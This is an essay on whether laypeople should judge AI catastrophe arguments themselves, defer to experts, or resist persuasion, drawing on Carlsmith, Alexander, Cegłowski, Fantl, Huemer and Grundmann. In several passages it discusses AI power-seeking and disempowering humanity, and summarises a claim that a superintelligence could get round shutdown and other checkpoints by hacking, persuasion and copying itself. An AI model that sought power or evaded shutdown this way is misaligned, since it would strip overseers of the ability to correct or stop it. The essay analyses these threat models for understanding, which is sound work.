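# Epistemic Learned Helplessness and Whether Laypeople Should Assess AI Risk Arguments Themselves

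## The question and the argument a layperson would have to assess

Epistemic learned helplessness, a phrase from an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the policy of not changing one's beliefs in response to arguments in a field where one knows one cannot tell true arguments from false ones. Someone who follows the policy can find no flaw in a convincing argument and still keep their earlier beliefs, on the grounds that a false argument would have sounded just as good. AI catastrophe arguments, which conclude that advanced AI could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without power, are an obvious candidate for this policy. They are long, they concern systems more capable than any now in use, and most people who encounter them are laypeople, meaning people without specialist knowledge of the question, however well educated.

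A layperson might typically encounter the argument in a book such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if AI companies succeed in building AI smarter than humans at everything, life on Earth will end. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, held that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct. Many of the book's readers are new to the subject. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was written by someone who had not thought much about AI risk before reading the book. Collier's less friendly review, *More Was Possible*, took newcomers to be the book's intended audience but complained that it leaves some premises half explained.

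Suppose such a reader rechecks the book's reasoning and cannot find a mistake. They could refuse to be persuaded anyway, which is epistemic learned helplessness. They could look for a proxy, a sign of what is true that does not require judging the argument, such as the share of experts who accept its conclusion. Or they could try direct assessment, which means working through the premises and reasoning themselves. The best policy is the one that leaves a layperson with the most accurate beliefs. Which policy does so is a separate question from whether the risk is high or low. Comparing the policies requires knowing what direct assessment would involve.

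### Six steps and a number

There is more than one argument for AI catastrophe. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential ones and begin with power-seeking, the claim that advanced AI systems would probably, under certain assumptions, seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote out a version of it premise by premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made six claims about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

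1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. (65%)
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
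4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. (40%)
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically cuts the value of the futures open to human civilisation. (95%)

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every mammal lays eggs, a dog is a mammal, so a dog lays eggs" is valid, even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, as in "every mammal breathes air, a whale is a mammal, so a whale breathes air." Carlsmith's argument is valid, because if all six premises are true, a catastrophe by 2070 follows. Whether a reader should accept the conclusion therefore depends on how probable the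 premises are.

Each figure assumes the steps before it, so the six can be multiplied to give an overall probability of about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051). A reader who finds premises 3 and 5 rather likely, and raises each from 40% to 80%, gets 21%, while one who finds both far-fetched, and lowers each to 10%, gets 0.3%. These readers accept the same logic and agree on the other four premises, but their answers differ by a factor of 64. When Carlsmith tested his own numbers this way, using low and then high values throughout, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework reached estimates that differed by a factor of roughly a million.

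So a layperson who cannot find a flaw in the argument has learned less than it seems, because an argument with this structure can have no flaw in the ordinary sense and still leave one careful reader mildly concerned and another badly frightened.

Carlsmith also doubted the multiplication itself. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the result. And a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, so 5% is a lower bound even on his own figures. As a partial check, he recast the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six by then. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential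 risk?”*, Soares praised the report's reasoning and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called the number "much too low".

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The six premise figures date from April 2021, before ChatGPT, and now serve to show how such an estimate works.

### What it takes to judge each step

Assessing premises 1 and 2 mostly requires technical knowledge of machine learning. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is his forecast of AI progress, based partly on his colleagues' research and on expert opinion. He invites readers with other forecasts to substitute theirs. The doubt about premise 2 is whether useful work needs a single system that plans and understands power, or whether a collection of narrow, specialised programs might be enough. Carlsmith says he is wary of his own intuitions about which tasks need which kind of system,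 and a layperson's intuitions are unlikely to be better.

Premise 3 is harder to assign to one field of expertise. Its core is the technical claim that developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives those systems end up with. Carlsmith nonetheless put the premise's probability no higher than 40%. It seemed plausible to him that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot, and he expected companies to hold back doubtful systems for fear of backlash, regulation and liability. Machine learning researchers are the experts on the technical claim, but they have no special authority on what companies will do.

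Premises 4 and 5 are mostly forecasts of that sort. For premise 4, Carlsmith weighed the early warnings he expected, and the strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, against a world full of actors with "widely varying degrees of caution" and a poor record of coordination on climate change. For premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his estimate) falls far short of the disempowerment of everyone. A historian, a diplomat or an attentive newspaper reader has something to contribute to both, though it is unclear whether anyone can forecast such things well decades ahead.

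Assessing premise 6 requires general reasoning, most of it moral. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists some ways philosophers might reject it. For example, they might hold that bringing future people into existence does not make the world better.

Laypeople can also use general reasoning to assess instrumental convergence, the idea behind premises 3 and 4 that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. Thorstad's main objection, which requires no knowledge of computing, is that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing so much that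 humanity is left with none. The catastrophe argument needs the claim that agents will pursue that much, and he thinks the usual defences establish something weaker.

A layperson can follow that and may well find it persuasive, but the next part of his case is harder for them to judge. To show that modern systems understand human values too well to make monstrous mistakes, Thorstad describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own, and Thorstad grants elsewhere in the paper that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce it. Knowing how much weight the refusal deserves takes technical background that a layperson lacks. So does assessing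 the mathematical theorems about power-seeking that occupy much of Thorstad's paper, which some researchers have offered where informal arguments failed to persuade.

The boundaries between steps are also partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits Carlsmith's premises into more specific claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Splitting the premises this way makes the technical questions easier to see but also increases their number.

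Carlsmith states his premises, but most people argue less explicitly. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of speakers on AI risk, including the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. The typical chain had between four and seven premises, and 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. That percentage is approximate because it assumes that each speaker had a coherent argument, though two human coders did check the chains for a sample of thirty speakers. Even so, a listener at a talk often has to supply a missing premise before assessing the argument, and may choose a better or worse one than the speaker had in mind.

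### Published objections

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three objections common in the press as premises and a conclusion, and judged whether each was valid and sound. The Distraction Argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this, citing new laws on deepfakes and steady or growing interest in AI ethics. The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so it is enough to work on those failings, with little need to study AI takeover. They replied that the claim becomes trivial if every possible disaster counts as human failing, and that finding out which failings matter may require studying takeover anyway. The Checkpoints for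 Intervention Argument holds that people will have several chances to intervene, because they can decline to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues replied that a superintelligence could get round the later checkpoints by hacking, persuasion and copying itself, and that stopping before one exists would take foresight and cooperation that AI companies have not shown.

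Distraction and Human Frailty concern where to spend attention and money, so they don't help a reader judge whether the catastrophe argument is sound. All six of Carlsmith's premises could be true even if both objections succeeded. Checkpoints does bear on the premises, chiefly premise 5, and it may be stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow. Their reply relies on defining superintelligence as an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain. Carlsmith assumes only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and he thought that human correction after early failures could well be enough to prevent the worst. A layperson has to keep track of which version of the catastrophe argument is being discussed, because a reply to an objection may work for one version and fail for another. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called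 in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues say they chose the most popular objections rather than covering all of them, and Thorstad's is not among the three.

Specialists disagree as well. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their views clustered around two pictures, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. By 2026 the argument was nevertheless mainstream, in the sense that leading researchers had signed public statements about it, philosophers debated it in academic papers, and Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* about how to confront AI's risks.

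### Evidence about the argument and evidence about the reader

Soundness is a property of an argument, while convincingness also depends on the person hearing it. The same pitch for a pyramid scheme may persuade a retired teacher and bore an accountant. The reader with the closed book knows that the argument convinces them and would like to know whether it is sound. People can find an unsound argument convincing or a sound one unconvincing.

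A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering new evidence. Someone who gets an email from a stranger promising an inheritance thinks the promise is almost certainly false before reading the details, and good spelling does little to change their mind. Carlsmith reports something like a low prior himself. He suspects that detailed visions of the future of this general type usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

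Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is. A driver who feels perfectly alert after three drinks still has good reason to trust their judgement of the road less. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk, his friends and colleagues, are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it, and that he is too, because he chose to work on the subject. This bears on how far he should trust his sense that the argument is a good one, not on whether machines will seek power. He says he tried to allow for it in his figures and found it difficult. A layperson who has read a single book on the subject has a similar problem, because the book's authors chose every consideration in it.

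## The case for refusing to be moved by arguments

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Scott Alexander, 2013) begins with a friend in business who was struggling to hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. ("Valid" here must mean something like "apparently sound".) Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

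His reason came from reading pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed devastating, and he could not believe he had fallen for the book. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

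He got out of this by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. So at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong, and he had not been able to tell which. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and, not wanting to spend thirty years learning the subject, decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now brings him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He adds that this is the correct Bayesian response if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones.

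The contradictions matter more here than the embarrassment, because anybody could fall for one bad book. Finding several incompatible theories equally convincing is good higher-order evidence that a reader cannot judge the field, and the reader can have that evidence without knowing which theory is false or relying on an expert. A layperson could run the same test on AI by reading the best pessimist they can find and then the best optimist. If each convinces them in turn, they have the same reason to doubt their judgment of the field that Alexander had with Velikovsky.

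### How far Alexander takes it

Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not when he faces "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks the average uneducated person should trust their own reasoning much less than he does, because a politician or a dishonest businessman could otherwise argue them into anything. He considers it sensible for such people to protect themselves by rejecting any belief that sounds weird. Because "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles, as he notes, this policy protects whatever people already believe, even when it is wrong.

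He gives doctors as an example of people who have the habit and terrorists as an example of people who lack it. Responsible doctors ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated them and pooled the results, which is reasonable if half or more of medical studies are wrong. He had read that terrorists are disproportionately well educated and that many are engineers. He suggests that a clever engineer may never have lost an argument badly enough to learn caution. This explanation is a guess about a study he does not name, so it is weak evidence.

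Alexander grants that people who never learn this helplessness are useful. They are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but only they can notice that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and make enough noise that everyone else considers the possibility. This is a good reason for some people to take strange arguments seriously, but a weaker reason for any particular layperson to do so, because what helps a society find its errors may leave most of the individuals who try it with worse beliefs. When a commenter said he would accept more homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population, Alexander replied, though neither had any data, that there would be many of them for each person whose beliefs improved.

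The version that Alexander reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in June 2019 leaves out a passage that shows where the policy is weakest. In the 2013 original, he called the book *Good Calories, Bad Calories* terrifying because it made a strong case that the medical establishment can be very wrong. He had no good way to decide whether it was another Velikovsky or a sign that the establishment was untrustworthy. Under the policy, he should ignore the argument and believe the experts, but the argument was about whether to believe the experts.

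Alexander could stop weighing Velikovsky's arguments because the professors all agreed. But a layperson who stops weighing arguments about AI finds, as Field did, that the experts are divided. They can distrust their own judgement, as Alexander did, but deferring to the experts does not tell them what to believe.

The first commenter on the 2013 essay, celandine13, used AI as a counterexample. She had been confused about the subject, so she read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who were AI researchers, and ended up fairly sure that her picture was accurate. Another commenter replied that they knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax.

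### Cegłowski and the visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, who works in the technology industry, applied Alexander's essay to AI in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk published on his website, Idle Words. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* argues that a machine able to improve its own design could quickly become far more intelligent than people and pursue its own goals at their expense.

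In his twenties, Cegłowski used to drive home at night through the Vermont forests, listening to a radio show about conspiracies and the paranormal. He would arrive terrified that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", and AI scenarios gave him the same feeling.

He asks his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You question them for an hour and end up completely persuaded. On the inside view, his term for direct assessment, you should now help humanity prepare. On the outside view, you ignore the content of the argument and notice that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and that everything you know about such people suggests a cult.

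Cegłowski then lists signs, separate from the arguments themselves, that make him wary of AI risk. He says its believers multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities and conclude that nothing else is worth working on. They expect a godlike being, several kinds of immortality and an imminent day of reckoning. They need money, and they give each other credit for outlandish ideas. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because they reason at length about something nobody can test.

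An outside sign is only useful as a proxy if it accompanies false claims more often than true ones, and some of these probably don't. Cegłowski presents the list as effects of "AI obsession" on the industry and the culture, and several items work better as descriptions of those effects than as evidence against the argument. Rich men who think they are Batman may be bad for the culture and still be right about AI. Any warning of a global disaster involves enormous stakes and urgency, including a correct one. Cegłowski's talk opens with an example from 1945, when someone asked, before the first test of an atomic bomb, whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists settled the question by calculation. Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate, though from the outside it would have looked like a few very clever people worrying about the end of the world.

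He replies that the physicists could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks we understand minds about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter. If so, a layperson has more excuse for going by appearances, because they have no reliable calculation to wait for.

The signs about testing and outlandishness are better proxies, because a group that cannot run experiments and rewards bold ideas will be slow to find its mistakes. They are also the most likely to change. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the line about string theory when it recommended the talk ten years later. But by then researchers could at least question working systems about the behaviour they feared, even if Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o proved little. The argument had also become mainstream. None of this shows that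 the argument is sound, but the signs have changed somewhat, and a person who relies on them has to check them again.

Cegłowski also gave eleven arguments against the substance of Bostrom's case before turning to the outside view. In one, he argues that greater intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a cat carrier. The arguments are short and funny, and a layperson may well find them convincing. But a layperson who has decided that they cannot judge arguments about superintelligence should discount these too, because otherwise they are applying the policy only to the conclusion they dislike.

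### Keeping a belief without finding the flaw

Alexander and Cegłowski both reason from having been too easy to persuade. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), gives a philosophical defence of refusing to budge that does not depend on a history like theirs. He starts by defining open-mindedness. You are open-minded towards an argument if you meet three conditions:

1. Bias, fear, wishful thinking and the like do not dispose you against being persuaded by it.
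2. You are not disposed to break the rules of careful inquiry unreasonably, for example by consulting only one side.
3. You are willing to be significantly persuaded if you spend significant time on the argument, find its steps compelling and cannot locate a flaw.

Fantl's argument depends mostly on the third condition, which he illustrates with the Kennedy assassination. A sceptic says that Lee Harvey Oswald's rifle took 2.3 seconds per shot, so three shots would have taken 6.9 seconds, and the official account allows only 5.6. The standard reply is that timing starts at the first shot, so only two intervals count, and these take 4.6 seconds. Suppose the sceptic agrees with every step of the reply and admits to having no answer, but still insists that something must be wrong with it. Fantl calls this sceptic closed-minded, even if they have thought carefully and have no stake in the matter.

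The sceptic is also mistaken, but Fantl thinks the same response can be reasonable elsewhere. A child who misses the hidden division by zero in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that 1 does not equal 0. Almost nobody puzzled by Zeno's ancient arguments against motion starts to doubt that things move. In these cases people keep their knowledge despite an unrebutted argument, meaning one in which they can find no flaw.

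Fantl extends this to controversial subjects. If a layperson knows something controversial, such as that vaccines don't cause autism, there are clever people trying to show otherwise, some of them with methods the layperson cannot check. So there could easily be an argument against it that the layperson would be unable to fault. But the layperson knew it despite that possibility, so coming across such an argument is not much of a surprise and should often make little difference. Fantl compares this to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Sam sees in a magic mirror that his home is in trouble and wants to go back. Galadriel points out that he already knew this might be happening, and had not wanted to leave his master then. By the same reasoning, Fantl says that amateurs are in some ways better protected than experts.

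This requires that the person already knows the thing. If they only just know it, or would have been very surprised to meet such an argument, they may no longer know it after hearing the argument. Fantl himself raises the worry that someone who denies global warming could use the same reasoning to dismiss climate science. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, part of his answer is that people don't know everything they believe about controversial subjects, and that advice can be correct even when it is hard to follow. The climate denier doesn't know that the planet isn't warming, because it is. This is true, but it doesn't help people work out whether they are in the denier's position themselves.

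The reviewer also doubts Fantl's explanation of the cases he gets right. Suppose you cannot fault an argument by the philosopher Graham Priest against the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. The reviewer agrees that you can go on believing the law, but only because you have good reason to think that most expert logicians do find fault with Priest's argument. If you had no idea what they thought, your belief would no longer be safe. The reviewer then imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and both meet an argument against it that neither can fault. The expert is more surprised and stops knowing. On Fantl's view, the novice apparently still knows, even after watching the expert give up. The reviewer thinks this cannot be right, and it does seem strange. If the reviewer is correct, a layperson in such cases is protected by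 a proxy, the opinion of experts, and stubbornness adds no further protection.

Fantl's defence does little for a layperson who wants to dismiss the AI catastrophe argument, because they probably don't know that its conclusion is false. They may feel that it is obviously false, and Fantl allows that such a feeling can amount to knowledge, perhaps because it sums up a lifetime of experience. He uses this to defend people who dismiss evidence for psychic powers. But while ordinary life gives people plenty of evidence that others can't read minds, nobody has experience of living alongside machines that outperform the best humans at science and strategy. Much of the disagreement is also about how likely catastrophe is. The two readers in the earlier example who adjusted Carlsmith's premises reached very different probabilities, and neither could claim to *know* that the other was wrong. Fantl's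 defence is no more help to a reader who has come to believe that AI will kill everyone and wants to dismiss the critics.

### Refusing to listen

Fantl says that if you know an argument is misleading, you should not be willing to let it lower your confidence. He concludes that you should often not engage with it at all, because listening with a closed mind while seeming open to persuasion is manipulative, and admitting that your mind is closed tends to put the other person off. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts the advice against open-mindedness but thinks closed-minded conversation is often worthwhile. If a good friend starts to repeat the QAnon conspiracy theory, you can try to understand what drew them to it without deceiving them or risking being persuaded yourself. She and Fantl disagree mainly about how to treat other people.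 The bigger danger to the accuracy of your own beliefs is that you will refuse to hear something you needed to know.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presses this point with an example in which a television programme is about to show many historians testifying that George Washington was not the first US president. Fantl accepts that a viewer who heard them would no longer know that he was. But before the programme starts, the viewer does know it, and so knows that the testimony will be misleading. By Fantl's principle, the viewer should change the channel. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology", in which people get knowledge and then hide.

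The objection is strong, because a layperson ought to want the testimony of many historians. Someone who avoids every challenge to their beliefs also avoids news that the experts have changed their minds. Alexander's version seems to escape this problem, since he believes what the archaeologists believe and would presumably change his mind if they did. In the case of AI, someone who heard Cegłowski in 2016, decided that AI catastrophe was nonsense and stopped reading about it would have missed the public statements that leading researchers later signed.

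In *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, Boyd Millar, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that where there is a clear expert consensus on a scientific question, laypeople have a duty to avoid unnecessary exposure to material that contradicts it, whatever they already believe. He contrasts this with the view of Neil Levy, another philosopher, that people should avoid material that contradicts their own beliefs. A climate sceptic following Levy's rule would not read the reports of the UN's climate panel, while one following Millar's could read them but should avoid sceptical material.

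Millar's reason is that laypeople are bad at protecting themselves from falsehoods. He cites psychological research suggesting that false claims on unfamiliar subjects affect what people think even when they don't believe them, and even after a correction. Experts are exempt because they know enough to reject most of the errors as they read, and may learn something from the rest. He argues that the duty follows whether we judge conduct by its results, by a rule against accepting some false beliefs in order to gain true ones, or by what an intellectually humble person would do. The argument from results is the easiest to test. It depends on the consensus being right more often than its critics, and on the harm from the critics' errors outweighing the value of the truths that only they report. Millar concedes that some such truths exist. He also says the duty covers only what people read and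 hear, so they need not believe whatever experts say.

Millar sets a high standard for a clear consensus. He reports that roughly 85% of the relevant scientists who give a view in surveys say humans are changing the climate, and that more than 95% of the papers that take a position agree. A layperson can check for a consensus by looking for surveys of scientists, review articles, or statements from bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. If there is one, Millar would have them avoid a book that denies it, even if its author is a legitimate climate scientist.

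Nothing like this exists for AI catastrophe. It isn't even clear whom to survey, since Carlsmith's premises span more than one field. So Millar's duty does not require a layperson to avoid either *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or its critics.

Millar's worry still applies, however. If he is right about the psychology, a newcomer who reads a book that warns of AI risk or dismisses it is as exposed to its errors as someone who reads an article denying climate change. But the newcomer has no consensus to help them decide which book to skip. They could skip both, but then they would be left with whatever they already thought about AI, which for most people is an impression from films and headlines.

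## The case for deferring to experts or suspending judgement

Scott Alexander deferred to archaeology professors after discovering that he was gullible about ancient history. Michael Huemer (2005) had already argued for much the same policy in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, for reasons that apply even to people who have never been fooled by a crackpot. He considers an ordinary person interested in a public controversy, who is not exceptionally intelligent and has no important evidence that the experts lack. This person prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one.

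Huemer considers three strategies, which he calls Credulity, Skepticism and Critical Thinking. Credulity means finding out what most experts believe and believing that, which amounts to deference. Skepticism means suspending judgement straight away. Critical Thinking, a strict form of direct assessment, means gathering evidence and arguments from all sides and judging for oneself, giving no weight to who holds which view. Textbooks usually recommend Critical Thinking to students, but Huemer finds it hard to see how it could ever be the best of the three in such a case.

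### Two instruments

He compares the choice to picking one of two measuring instruments, where one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. You would use the more accurate one, or neither if a 20% chance of error is too high, but you would never choose the less accurate one, even if it were your own eyesight.

Where experts have reached a consensus, as they have on evolution, a layperson who assesses the evidence directly may agree with the experts, disagree, or remain undecided. A layperson who agrees gains nothing beyond what deferring would have given them. One who disagrees is probably wrong, because the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. One who remains undecided has probably missed a true belief that they could have had by deferring.

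Where experts have not reached a consensus, as on gun control, a layperson who studies the question and remains undecided could have saved themselves the effort. If they do reach a firm view, Huemer thinks they have little reason to trust it, because experts, who have every advantage over them, have failed to settle the question. If experts split evenly between yes and no, half of them are wrong, so following one picked at random is no more reliable than tossing a coin.

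The case for suspending judgement when experts are evenly split is weaker than the case for deferring to a consensus, because half of the experts are right. A layperson who could tell which half would do very well. Worsnip argues in *Deference to Experts* that they usually can't. If there were good reasons to distrust one side, he says, we would not count its members as genuine experts. So when genuine experts disagree widely, outsiders probably have no way to tell who is right. He calls it hubris to think you can settle a question alone that the experts collectively could not.

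Huemer does not say how much agreement counts as a consensus. The more strongly a person prefers having no answer to having a wrong one, the more agreement they should require before deferring.

### The student who has thought critically

Huemer also poses a puzzle for professors who tell their students to think for themselves. In it, a student tells a professor that he has thoroughly studied ethics and concluded that non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements do not express beliefs, is correct. The professor has never had time to study the question, but knows that the student is sincere, has passed a course in critical thinking and has done his best. Huemer asks whether the professor should now believe in non-cognitivism.

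Hardly anyone would say yes. But if the student's method is too unreliable to convince the professor, it is hard to see why it should convince the student. The student has seen the arguments, while the professor has only heard the verdict, but seeing them only helps someone who can judge them. The professor also knows that many other people have studied the same arguments carefully and come to different conclusions. The student could learn this too, and Huemer sees no reason why it should trouble the student less than the professor.

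The puzzle applies equally to AI. Suppose a friend with no technical background spends a month reading about it and tells you that the chance of catastrophe is 30%. You would probably not adopt that figure just because your friend arrived at it. If so, you should be wary of any figure you reached after a month of your own reading.

Huemer argues against combining your own view with the experts'. He says your impression should count for less than one typical expert's, so it would barely affect the result when there are many experts. Including it might help slightly, but people tend to overrate their own impressions, and he thinks the risk of giving yours too much weight outweighs any gain. David Friedman, in *Me vs Huemer*, instead prefers looking at the arguments to trusting the experts.

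A layperson who follows Huemer's advice should reject it, because most of the experts on how to form beliefs are philosophers, and he admits that most of them recommend critical thinking. Huemer answers that he wrote the paper for philosophers, who cannot defer to expert opinion about his argument until enough of them have judged it on its merits. If it convinces them, they can tell everyone else. This is a fair answer, but it leaves laypeople waiting for philosophers to judge the argument, and Worsnip describes the strongest form of the view as controversial. A layperson cannot accept Huemer's reasoning in the way he recommends, although this does not show that the reasoning is wrong.

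### Giving your own reasons no weight

In *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), Thomas Grundmann argues that laypeople should give their own reasons no weight once they know what an epistemic authority believes. By an authority he means someone you have good reason to think is an expert, is better than you at judging the subject, and has very likely considered all the relevant evidence you have. He thinks you may still use reasons from outside the subject, such as the person's credentials, whether their colleagues agree with them, and whether someone has bribed them.

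One of Grundmann's arguments is about track records. Suppose an authority is 55% confident that a claim is true, you are only 10% confident, and you trust the authority twice as much as yourself. The weighted average is 40%, so you end up disbelieving a claim the authority believes. Grundmann concludes that if you give your own view any weight, it will sometimes outweigh the view of someone more reliable, and your record will suffer. In this example, though, overruling the authority would make your record only slightly worse, because an authority who is right to be 55% confident will still be wrong in 45 of every 100 such cases.

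His other argument is better. Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, tells you that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you do the sum yourself and get the same answer, you have added nothing. If you get a different answer, you have probably made a mistake. Your own reasoning is useless here because Bryan has already considered everything you would, and done it better.

This condition is demanding, and AI experts meet it for only some of Carlsmith's premises. A machine learning researcher has probably considered anything a layperson could say about how developers train models, but may never have considered what a diplomat knows about how governments behave after a near-disaster, which bears on premises 4 and 5. By Grundmann's definition, the researcher is not an authority for the diplomat on those premises.

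The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people would do better to follow an authority except when what it says is highly doubtful. Grundmann replies that laypeople are bad at spotting such cases, and gives the example of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a car is behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different one with no car behind it and offers to let you switch to the remaining door. About 85% of people stay with their first choice because the odds look even. But the first choice is wrong two times in three, so switching wins two times in three. Mathematicians are right about this, but their answer sounds crazy to most people.

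Grundmann's reply also limits Alexander's advice that uneducated people should reject whatever sounds weird. Weirdness is a poor reason to ignore what most experts in a field believe, though it may be a good enough reason to ignore a stranger's theory.

Grundmann does not want people to follow lone experts either. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that a virus causes AIDS and published his view in respected journals. A layperson could not have refuted him, but could have noticed that his colleagues had considered and rejected his arguments. Grundmann admits that his rule would lead laypeople astray if politics had corrupted a whole field, as it did Soviet biology under Stalin, but he doubts that many of them would have seen through the fraud by their own reasoning.

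Worsnip distinguishes the claim that a real expert's opinion is strong evidence, which is hard to deny, from the much more controversial claim that it should *replace* your own judgement. He thinks Lackey's objection to replacement has force when a single expert says something absurd, but much less when nearly all the experts agree. He also finds replacement plausible when a layperson is incompetent to read the evidence, as most people are with raw climate data, but not when they are only somewhat worse at it than an expert.

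The technical part of Carlsmith's premise 3 resembles the climate data, but premise 6 is mostly moral. Worsnip points out that an expert on how a virus spreads has no special authority on how to weigh the risk of infection against the harm of isolating people. Likewise, someone who builds AI systems has no special authority on whether humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

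### Finding the experts

Deference also takes some thinking. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, argues that any reasonable form of deference involves critical thinking, so if deferring is responsible, critical thinking is too. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, calls this an implementation problem. Unless someone has polled the relevant experts, a person who wants to defer has to work out who they are and what most of them believe. Most accounts of critical thinking would include that. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) likewise calls it unrealistic to define critical thinking as a refusal to rely on anyone else.

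Huemer can accept much of this, because checking someone's credentials is compatible with deference as he defines it and does not require judging the person's arguments. But the objection does show that deference requires skill, sometimes a lot. Worsnip points out that experts defined by their titles and positions are easy to find but may not deserve trust, while experts defined as people who are reliably right do deserve trust, but checking whether they have been right takes expertise.

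Choosing which experts to trust is especially hard with AI catastrophe, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Credentials don't identify the right experts either, because Carlsmith's premises span several fields, and a layperson has to form a view about which premises are doubtful before choosing which field to ask.

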